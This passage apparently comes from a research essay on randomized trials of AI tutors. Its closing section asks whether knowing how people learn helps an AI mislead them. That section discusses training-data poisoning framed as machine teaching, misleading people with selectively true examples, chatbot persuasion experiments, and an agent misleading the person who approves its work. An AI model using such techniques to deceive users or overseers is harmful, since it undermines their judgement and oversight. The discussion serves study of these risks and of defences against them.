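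The Harvard comparison also changed several things at once. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, Kestin gave the tutor the correct solutions and the feedback notes he planned to use in class. He instructed it to keep its replies short, reveal one step at a time and encourage students to try first. Students did the same activities with and without the tutor, but with it they worked alone at their own pace, while in class they worked in groups at the class's pace. Kestin and Miller think both the personal feedback and the self-pacing helped. A well-written worksheet might have provided the self-pacing without AI.

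The British trial came closer to isolating the AI's effect. When a pupil in the tutoring group got the first question of a unit wrong, the platform opened a chat and chose at random whether a human tutor or LearnLM would write the replies. A human tutor checked every message from LearnLM. Pupils outside the tutoring group saw a written hint about their mistake instead.

When pupils then retried the same question, they got it right 93.0% of the time after help from LearnLM, 91.2% after help from a human tutor and 65.4% after a hint. On the first question of the next topic, LearnLM's lead over hints shrank from about 28 percentage points to 10, and the human tutors' lead shrank from about 26 to 4.5. Conversations therefore outperformed hints mainly in helping pupils correct the mistake they had just made.

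Students tutored by LearnLM did 5.5 points better on the next topic than students with human tutors, but the plausible range runs from 1.4 points worse to 12.4 points better. The researchers put the probability that LearnLM was really better at 93.6%, and are almost certain that it was better than the hints.

Even this trial did not test an AI working alone. The human tutors sent 76.4% of LearnLM's drafts with at most two characters changed, so most of the words were the model's, but its pupils also benefited from a tutor's judgement. As Oreopoulos and Low point out, the platform presented the tutor as a person, and pupils may try harder for a person. LearnLM also had less to diagnose than most tutors, because the platform gave it an explanation of the misconception behind each wrong answer.

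Another way to combine AI and human tutors is to have the AI only advise the human. The Stanford SCALE Initiative's *Two Emerging Strategies for Using AI in Tutoring* describes a trial with 1,000 primary-school pupils in which some of the human tutors got suggested replies from an AI called Tutor CoPilot. Pupils whose tutors had the suggestions were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic. The AI seems to have helped most when tutors were less experienced or lower-rated, with gains of up to 9 points for their pupils.

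#### Choosing the next exercise

Chung and colleagues isolated a single part of teaching. All the pupils in Taipei had the same lectures and could use the same chatbot. GPT-4o had drafted the exercises, and teaching assistants had checked them. Half the pupils got exercises in a fixed order from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each exercise in four steps:

1. A language model reads the pupil's code and chat, and estimates how many serious attempts the pupil needed and how productive the chat was.
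2. The algorithm updates a learner model, which consists of the pupil's starting level, the highest level the pupil could reach in this module and how fast the pupil learns.
3. It simulates many possible sequences of exercises for such a pupil and finds the one with the best predicted result.
4. It sets the first exercise in that sequence, then repeats the process after the pupil has solved it.

Pupils with chosen exercises scored 0.15 SD higher on a written exam taken without devices. Both groups had the chatbot, so it can't explain the difference by itself. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while pupils who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The analysis excludes 277 pupils who dropped out, were suspected of cheating or were not comparable for other reasons, but dropout did not differ significantly between the groups.

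This is the best evidence among the five trials that a learner model helps people learn. Modeling a learner could also be useful outside human teaching, since STAT used a profile of a model's weaknesses to choose training problems for it. But the algorithm in Taipei needed data on how real pupils progress. Chung and colleagues had set it up with results from a pilot course the summer before, which would be little help in predicting how a language model learns Python.

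#### Practice with and without Khanmigo

In Tennessee, pupils who were behind in mathematics already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each of 18 schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly assigned some year groups to spend this session on Khan Academy exercises, with Khanmigo available to help. The other year groups kept their usual sessions, which in 14 of the schools included other practice software.

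The gain was 0.02 SD in the first year, which could easily be chance, and 0.08 SD in the second, when pupils practised more. Khan Academy's exercises, rather than the AI, could account for all of it. Each hour of practice raised scores by about 0.007 SD. An earlier study of the same platform without AI found about 0.005 SD per hour on average, and 0.009 in the classes where pupils mastered skills most efficiently.

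Among the pupils who had Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills each week also improved more on the test. Pupils who chatted more with it did not improve more than others who had mastered the same number of skills. Neither comparison was randomized, but both fit the view that practice produced the gain and conversation contributed little.

Sal Khan, who founded Khan Academy, prefers a larger figure. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, he argues that the number to look at is 0.14 SD, the estimated effect of taking part for the whole second year. Many pupils left the remedial sessions once they had caught up, but the researchers rightly kept them in the analysis. Pupils in the Khanmigo year groups spent about 61% of that year in the sessions, and dividing the average gain by this share gives

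0.084 / 0.61 ≈ 0.14

The calculation assumes that pupils gained nothing from the program after they left. If they kept some benefit, 0.14 is too high. The estimate also covers the exercises and Khanmigo together, so it doesn't show that the AI taught anyone more.

The program was still good value, at about $15 per pupil per year. Intensive human tutoring raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations a year but costs several thousand dollars per pupil.

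### Why the gains differ so much

Classes in Sierra Leone used Gemini for about 15 hours in nine weeks, while pupils in Tennessee spent about 11 hours on the whole practice program in the entire second year. The total gain in Sierra Leone was about three times as large, but the gain per hour was only about twice as large (0.016 SD against 0.008). In both places the new sessions replaced other mathematics lessons, so neither gain came from extra lesson time.

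The quality of the alternative probably explains some of the rest. Qualified teachers are scarce in Sierra Leone, especially in the countryside. In Tennessee, the comparison pupils worked in groups of roughly four to eight with a teacher or specialist, and many had software that adapted to their level. The same tutor would look better in Sierra Leone than in Tennessee. This can't explain the Harvard result, because the tutor there was compared with a well-taught class. Students worked on problems together and then heard an explanation, a method Kestin's colleagues had refined for years.

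Harvard's test, however, was much easier to improve on because it covered only the lesson's topic and students took it as soon as the lesson ended. If the tutor really doubled their gain, students must have averaged about 2.8 before the lesson, gaining 1.6 points with the tutor and 0.8 in class. Nobody tested whether the extra 0.8 points lasted until the next week. In Sierra Leone, half the questions covered material from the weeks of the trial, and the rest covered the wider curriculum and earlier foundations. Tennessee's test covered middle-school mathematics in general, so two weeks of good work on fractions would hardly change the score.

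The exam in Taipei gives the best evidence of lasting learning, because students took it at the end of a five-month course, when some of the material was months old. Oreopoulos and Low could not tell whether first-year gains lasted over the summer, because the gains were so small. The British trial measured only progress to the next topic. Eedi's *Launched* describes a larger 12-week follow-up with 1,525 pupils in ten schools, which will use a separate mathematics test.

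Even effects in standard deviations are not fully comparable. Scores vary less among pupils who are all behind than across a whole year group, so the same improvement is larger when expressed in that group's standard deviations. For example, the second-year gain in Tennessee is 0.084 SD using the standard deviation of all pupils in the schools, but 0.116 SD using that of the comparison pupils.

Translating effects into years of schooling makes the problem worse. *Teaching with Gemini* equates its 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of extra progress, while Chung and colleagues equate their 0.15 SD with six to nine months. Both calculations use the formula

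extra years = effect / usual progress per year

The figures for Sierra Leone imply that pupils there usually progress by about 0.15 to 0.21 SD per year, which is typical of poorer countries. Chung and colleagues assume 0.20 to 0.30 SD for Taiwan. At Taiwan's rate, the gain in Sierra Leone would equal only 0.9 to 1.3 years of schooling. The same improvement can therefore look like more years of schooling where pupils normally learn more slowly.

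### Who starts the conversation

A tutor can't teach much to a pupil who doesn't talk to it. Oreopoulos and Low had records of what 563 pupils wrote to Khanmigo in the second year. Of these pupils, 96% tried it at least once, but the typical pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which the pupil made a mistake.

When pupils did write, they seldom discussed mathematics. The messages were:

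- 39.4% bare answers to Khanmigo's questions, such as a number;
- 24.2% clicks on suggested requests for help;
- 14.5% mathematical questions or steps of reasoning;
- 12.6% low-effort replies, such as "idk" or a request for the answer;
- 9.3% off-task, such as requests for jokes.

Some pupils who gave bare answers may have been cooperating, since Khanmigo teaches by asking questions. But pupils who wanted to know why an answer was wrong usually had to ask, and few did. Oreopoulos told the education news site Chalkbeat that the tutor is "ready to go" for a keen student, but most students don't use it that way.

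In the three trials that found larger gains from an AI tutor than from the main comparison or hints, students did not have to arrange the conversation themselves. At Harvard, staff supervised sessions at fixed times over Zoom. Eedi's platform opened a chat after a student made a mistake. In Sierra Leone, teachers wrote the opening prompts, and 69% of pupils reached the 12 hours of use the researchers had asked for. The researchers had expected much less, because voluntary use of new educational tools is often around 5%.

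In January 2026, Khan Academy changed Khanmigo so that its window opened automatically soon after an exercise loaded. Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often pupils wrote to it, even after mistakes. Khan Academy blames a combination of pupils' reluctance to seek help and an interface that waited for them to ask. It has since built Khanmigo into the exercises, but the trial ended before schools received that version.

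Having a person in the room may not be enough either. *Access is Not Enough* (2026), by Robinson, Gormley and colleagues at Stanford, tested whether human helpers could get young children to use an AI reading tutor. Programme staff were the helpers in an after-school trial, and older pupils were the helpers in a trial during school hours. The helpers encouraged the children and solved technical problems but did not teach reading.

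| | After school | During school |
|---|---|---|
| Children with a helper | 84 | 36 |
| Children without a helper | 90 | 145 |
| Ever used the tutor, without a helper | 60.7% | 53.3% |
| Weekly use without a helper | 2.2 minutes | 5.2 minutes |
| Extra weekly use with a helper | 1.0 minute | 4.4 minutes |

Children were supposed to have at least two half-hour sessions a week, and the provider recommends at least 30 minutes of use. The helpers added only about 22 minutes of use over the whole after-school trial and 98 minutes over the other. Neither trial found a gain in reading, which is unsurprising after so little practice. The helpers achieved these increases even though their sessions left only about 15 minutes for the tutor, half the time planned for children working alone. But many children evidently missed most of their sessions, a problem that neither a friendly helper nor a better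 model can do much to fix.

Children who were already doing better were more likely to use the reading tutor. Stronger pupils also gained more from the lessons in Sierra Leone. Each additional standard deviation (SD) in a pupil's first test score went with a gain 0.195 SD larger. If an average pupil gained 0.258 SD, one who started 1 SD below average gained only about 0.06 SD, and one who started 1 SD above gained about 0.45 SD. Weak readers may struggle to hold a written conversation, and the researchers suspect that motivation, reading and familiarity with computers were all obstacles.

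The pattern was reversed in Taipei, where beginners gained more. The algorithm there chose the next exercise whatever the pupil wrote, so pupils did not need to know what to ask. The subjects and countries differ too much for a firm comparison, but a tutor that chooses what pupils do next may suit weaker pupils better than one that relies on their questions.

### Whether the limit is effort or the model

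Oreopoulos and Low conclude that engagement, rather than the tutor's ability, limited learning in Tennessee. The Harvard result makes it more plausible that models were already good enough for some teaching. With correct solutions, careful instructions and a supervised hour, a tutor running on a 2023 model did better than a good class. The British tutors found only five factual errors in LearnLM's 3,617 drafts. On this view, developers and schools could raise learning considerably with better lesson plans, fixed session times and tutors that respond to mistakes unprompted, none of which would make an agent more capable.

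But pupils' effort can depend on how well they are taught. In Taipei, pupils whose exercises suited them spent longer on the platform and made more attempts, although they completed no more exercises than the others. They also had more productive conversations with the same chatbot. Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to this extra engagement. Their analysis can't prove it, because they did not assign time at random and unmeasured differences between pupils could affect both time and scores. If they are right, better teaching partly caused the effort, and pupils can seem uninterested because their tutor teaches badly.

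The changes that British tutors made to LearnLM's drafts suggest the same. The largest group, 44.3%, adjusted the pace, often because pupils were losing patience. LearnLM would keep asking probing questions after a pupil had understood and wanted to move on. Another 19.5% changed the tone. One tutor liked to greet a returning pupil by name, which LearnLM could not do because nobody had given it records of earlier sessions. Product design can supply that memory, but noticing from a few typed words that a child is fed up depends more on the model's ability, and stronger models may be better at it.

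A defender of stronger models could argue that pupils may have ignored Khanmigo because talking to it was not worth the trouble. A model that spoke, drew diagrams, watched a pupil's working and remembered last week's difficulty might get more of their attention than a text box did. Oreopoulos and Low accept that this is an open question. Kestin told the Hechinger Report, an education news organisation, that AI was not yet good at tasks that require knowing a lot about a person, such as choosing a metaphor that might work for them, but he was judging much older models.

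The team behind the trial in Sierra Leone is more sceptical, even though Google makes the model. It expects that helping pupils who start behind will take deliberate work on lessons and relationships, and will not follow automatically from better accuracy, explanations or personalisation. The trial can't settle this, because every class using Gemini switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.0 Pro at the same time, three weeks before the end, which left no group on the older model for comparison.

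#### A trial that could tell

Researchers could vary the model and the design separately. They would give all pupils the same exercises in the same order and the same amount of lesson time, then assign each pupil at random to one of four tutors:

| | Waits for the pupil to ask | Starts a conversation after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | Tutor A | Tutor B |
| Current model | Tutor C | Tutor D |

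Pupils would not know which model they had. The researchers would record how often pupils responded after a mistake, then test them without AI a few weeks after the course. If a stronger model is enough to motivate pupils, those with C should use their tutor more and learn more than those with A. If design is the limit, B should beat A by about as much as D beats C, and changing the model should make little difference. A large lead for D alone would mean that a tutor needs both a capable model and a design that makes use of it. Another group would do the exercises without a tutor, to show whether even D helps pupils learn more.

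Such a trial would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% threshold, each side of a comparison needs about

n = 15.7 / d²

pupils. A difference of 0.1 SD between the two models therefore requires about 1,570 pupils with each, or 3,140 in all, and the same pupils can serve for the comparison of designs. If an earlier test predicts half of the variation in final scores, half as many are enough. Finding out whether the stronger model helps 0.1 SD more with one design than with the other takes four times as many.

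The trial should also last most of a school year. Teachers in Sierra Leone reported that pupils rushed to class for their sessions with Gemini, but nine weeks is too short to know how much of their enthusiasm came from novelty. If pupils with the current model were still working harder in the spring, and remembered more in the summer, progress in general models would be improving both tutors and agents.

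## Whether knowing how people learn also helps to mislead them

A tutor that works with a pupil for most of a school year could learn in detail what the pupil believes, overlooks and forgets. That knowledge could also help someone mislead the pupil. This objection to the no-use claim holds even if agents never need to teach anyone. If a person has to approve an agent's work, misleading that person may help the agent get approval. This is one reason the teaching that Kim and colleagues propose depends on a cooperative model.

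### One method with two targets

Machine teaching works the same way whether the conclusion it leads a learner to is true or false. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, consider an attacker who can alter the data a program learns from. In the notation used earlier for teaching, the attacker's problem is

minimise R(θ̂) + E(D, D₀), where θ̂ = A(D)

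A is again the learner and θ̂ its conclusion, but D is now the altered data, and R measures how far θ̂ is from what the attacker wants. E measures how much D differs from the original data D₀, since small changes are harder to notice. A teacher's problem has the same form, with the truth as the target and the effort of the lesson in place of E. Mei and Zhu call this a "direct mapping from teacher to attacker". In one example, a program fits a line to the number of days a lake freezes each year. The line fitted to the real data slopes down, which indicates warming, and the attacker wants a line that doesn't slope down.

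A deceiver may not need to alter anything to mislead a human learner. Suppose a child is unsure whether to borrow in subtraction or just take the smaller digit from the larger. A teacher would show 81 − 38 = 43, which the faulty rule gets wrong. A deceiver who wanted the child to keep the faulty rule would show only problems like 84 − 32 = 52, where both methods give the same answer. Every example is true, and both the teacher and the deceiver need to know about the faulty rule to choose their examples well.

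Mei and Zhu assume that the attacker knows exactly how the learner works, which they call a strong assumption. The shared equation shows that knowledge of a learner can be used either to teach or to mislead, but because nobody knows a person that well, it doesn't show how much such knowledge would help anyone mislead a person.

### Teaching and deceiving in people

Psychologists have found that people teach and deceive in much the same way. In a game designed by Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011), in *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, a boat fills one, two or three windows in a row, without gaps. An informant who knows where the boat is opens two windows, and the learner guesses whether the third shows boat or water. Warner and colleagues model the informant's choice as

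P(d | h) ∝ P(h | d)^α

Here h is the boat's true position, d is the pair of windows the informant opens, and P(h | d) is the probability the learner then assigns to that position. The formula is the same for a teacher and a misleader except for α, which is 1 for the teacher and −1 for the misleader.

If the boat fills all three windows, opening both ends leaves only one possibility, so P(h | d) = 1. Opening the middle and either end leaves two, so P(h | d) = 1/2. A teacher therefore gives the three choices weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/2, and opens both ends 50% of the time. A misleader gives them weights of 1, 2 and 2, and opens both ends 20% of the time. These figures assume a learner who doesn't yet ask why the informant chose those windows.

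The 64 students who played the game in pairs were much more decisive. With this boat, teachers opened both ends 98% of the time and misleaders did so 1% of the time. Learners guessed correctly 87% of the time with a teacher and 51% with a misleader, which is about chance, even though everything the misleaders showed them was true.

Young children can also choose evidence to teach or mislead. In *Controlling the message*, Rhodes, Bonawitz and colleagues (2015) showed 64 children aged about 4 to 6 which blocks made a toy spin, then had them pick two blocks to show a puppet. Of the 32 children who had to teach the puppet the rule, 20 picked the best pair for their task, as did 18 of the 32 who had to trick it. But the children reliably tricked the puppet only when they could do it with true evidence, such as by showing it only red blocks when every block worked. When they had to give a false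 demonstration, they did no better than chance.

In *Planning with Theory of Mind*, Ho, Saxe and Cushman (2022) explain the overlap by arguing that people use a single model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions. They imagine Harold, who wants lunch from a food truck and thinks it is in the north car park when it is in the south one. His colleague Grace can correct him by telling him to look out of the south window. If she doesn't want another colleague to find out where the truck is, she can say that there are free T-shirts in the south car park, which Harold would want and the other colleague wouldn't. Both plans depend on knowing what Harold believes and wants. But Ho and colleagues add that people also influence each other by habit, repeating whatever has worked before, so a persuader can succeed without understanding the listener.

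### What makes chatbots persuasive

If AI models persuaded people mainly by knowing a lot about them, personal information should make the models much more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking with a model that tried to persuade them.

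| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message from it | 2.9 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply with a second model that predicts belief change (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.4 |
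| Training on about 9,000 persuasive conversations (open models) | 0.3, possibly chance |

The personal information included the participant's initial rating and written reasons for it, and in some versions facts such as age and party. No version added more than one point to persuasion. Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, so personal information added about as much as one or two extra claims. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts made it more persuasive, but only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

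A later experiment also suggests that the amount of information matters to persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. The AI beat elite debaters by 4.6 points, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had since been coached. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, open questions or the other person's values did no better than those who relied on facts.

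These results weaken the objection considerably, because giving an AI tutor a better picture of each pupil seems to add little to its power to persuade.

Results from other studies are less consistent. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites a 900-person experiment by Salvi and colleagues, in which GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without it. Both the persuader and the information differed, so personalisation may account for only part of the difference. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026), personalised appeals raised more money for charity than generic ones in one study but not in the other. Appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so an inaccurate model of a learner can make persuasion less effective than having no model.

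The 0.4 points also measure only the value of information supplied in advance. Every model in that experiment could read the participant's replies and respond to them, which is how a tutor learns most of what it knows about a pupil. Some of the 2.9 points that conversation added may come from this adaptation, and some from having room for more facts. The model that chose replies by predicting belief change may have worked partly as a learner model, although it also made more factual claims.

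These conversations lasted minutes, while a tutor may know a pupil for months. Google DeepMind's *Tailored to you* (2026) followed 992 people who asked a model for advice every day for five days. Several changes in how they dealt with the model came mainly from repeated use, but personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. Five days is too short to rule out a larger effect from a tutor that a pupil has come to trust.

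#### Getting people to act

An agent may need someone to act rather than believe something. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. The versions that changed attitudes most did not get the most signatures.

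Information also mattered less here. Of eight strategies, supplying facts about the issue had the smallest effect, adding 16.2 points. Helping people plan how to act added 21.2, and letting the model mix strategies as it went added 23.7. Skill at motivating pupils might therefore help a model get people to act, but the gain looks modest, since even the least effective strategy worked well.

### When knowing the listener matters

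Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a game in which a persuader, to win, has to choose which facts to reveal based on what the target already knows and wants. The target chooses among three policy proposals and knows only some of their effects. If the persuader reveals nothing, or everything, the target chooses the wrong proposal.

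The first target was a simple program that ignored rhetoric. When persuaders had to find out the target's information and preferences by asking, OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025, won 6% of games, no better than a persuader that revealed facts at random, while people won 29%. When Moore and colleagues gave the persuaders those details, o3 won 65% and people won 22%.

They then replaced the program with people who played the same part. o3 won 51% of these games even when it had to ask for the information, against 34% for human persuaders, and already having the information did not significantly improve its results. Moore and colleagues had to exclude more than half of the games, mostly because the person playing the target had not followed the assigned preferences at the start. Still, o3 seems to have persuaded people without needing to understand them.

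The first result still gives the objection some support. A person who checks an agent's work should ignore rhetoric and look for relevant facts, so in that respect a good checker is more like the program than like a survey participant. o3's success rate against the program rose from 6% to 65% when it had information about the program's knowledge and preferences. Newer models may also be better at finding out such information themselves, since most of those that Harootonian and colleagues tested in 2026 chose lessons almost as well as an ideal teacher.

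### Which parts of teaching would carry over

Knowledge of people's misconceptions is the kind of teaching knowledge most likely to help a deceiver. The NUMI tutor wrote plausible wrong steps for pupils to reject, and a model that can do that can probably also write a false claim that people will find convincing.

Knowing how attention works could also help a model mislead people. A good tutor keeps explanations short, but so far models have persuaded people by doing the opposite. The AI that beat the debaters sent long replies at once, which Hackenburg and colleagues suggest may have given people less chance to question its claims. A model trained to give one short step at a time might become less persuasive by default, although a different instruction could reverse that.

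Spaced practice is less obviously useful for misleading people. In the same study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, so anyone who wanted a lasting change of opinion would have to repeat the message. But spaced practice works when pupils try to recall what they learned, and few people would sit through reviews of a political argument. Someone who only wants a signature or a donation doesn't need the person to remember the argument next month.

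Of the skills used in teaching, withholding answers seems the least useful for misleading people. A teacher who withholds an answer makes the pupil work it out, which differs from selecting evidence by leaving out inconvenient facts, as a deceiver does. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, models told to use deep canvassing, a method built on listening and non-judgemental questions, were less persuasive than models told simply to persuade.

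None of these experiments trained a model to tutor and then measured whether it had become more persuasive or manipulative. In the closest experiment, training on thousands of successful persuasive conversations made a model barely more persuasive, so copying tutoring conversations is unlikely to add much. Rewarding a model for its effect on a listener might be different, because choosing replies by their predicted effect did increase persuasion. Researchers could test this directly with the tutors that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning. They would have the original model and the tutor argue for both true and false claims, then compare how far each changed people's minds.

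### Whether good teaching makes people harder to mislead

Even if better tutoring slightly helped deceivers, it might protect pupils more, because people who know a subject should be better at spotting false claims about it. In the comparison with human persuaders, the AI's lead was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This is weak support, because it measures the AI's lead over humans rather than its whole effect, and people who know more may differ in other ways. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) mentions another study in which the effect of deceptive AI arguments varied with knowledge of the topic.

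But in the same comparison, people who had heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

Recognising what the other person is trying to do may help more. Warner and colleagues repeated their game without telling learners whether the informant was helping them. Learners rated teachers 3.9 on average and misleaders −2.5, on a scale from −10 (extremely deceptive) to 10 (extremely helpful), though the researchers had excluded 15 pairs who seemed to misunderstand the instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot persuades people less when they know it is trying to persuade them. About 96% of that chatbot's claims passed an accuracy check, so checking facts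 would have done little to protect people. Teaching them how someone can mislead with true examples might protect them more.

The tutoring trials did not test whether pupils could resist a false argument. To find out, researchers could have a tutor teach half of a group about an issue, wait a few weeks, and then have a persuasive model argue for true claims with some people and false ones with others. Good teaching should make people reject more of the false claims without making them reject the true ones.
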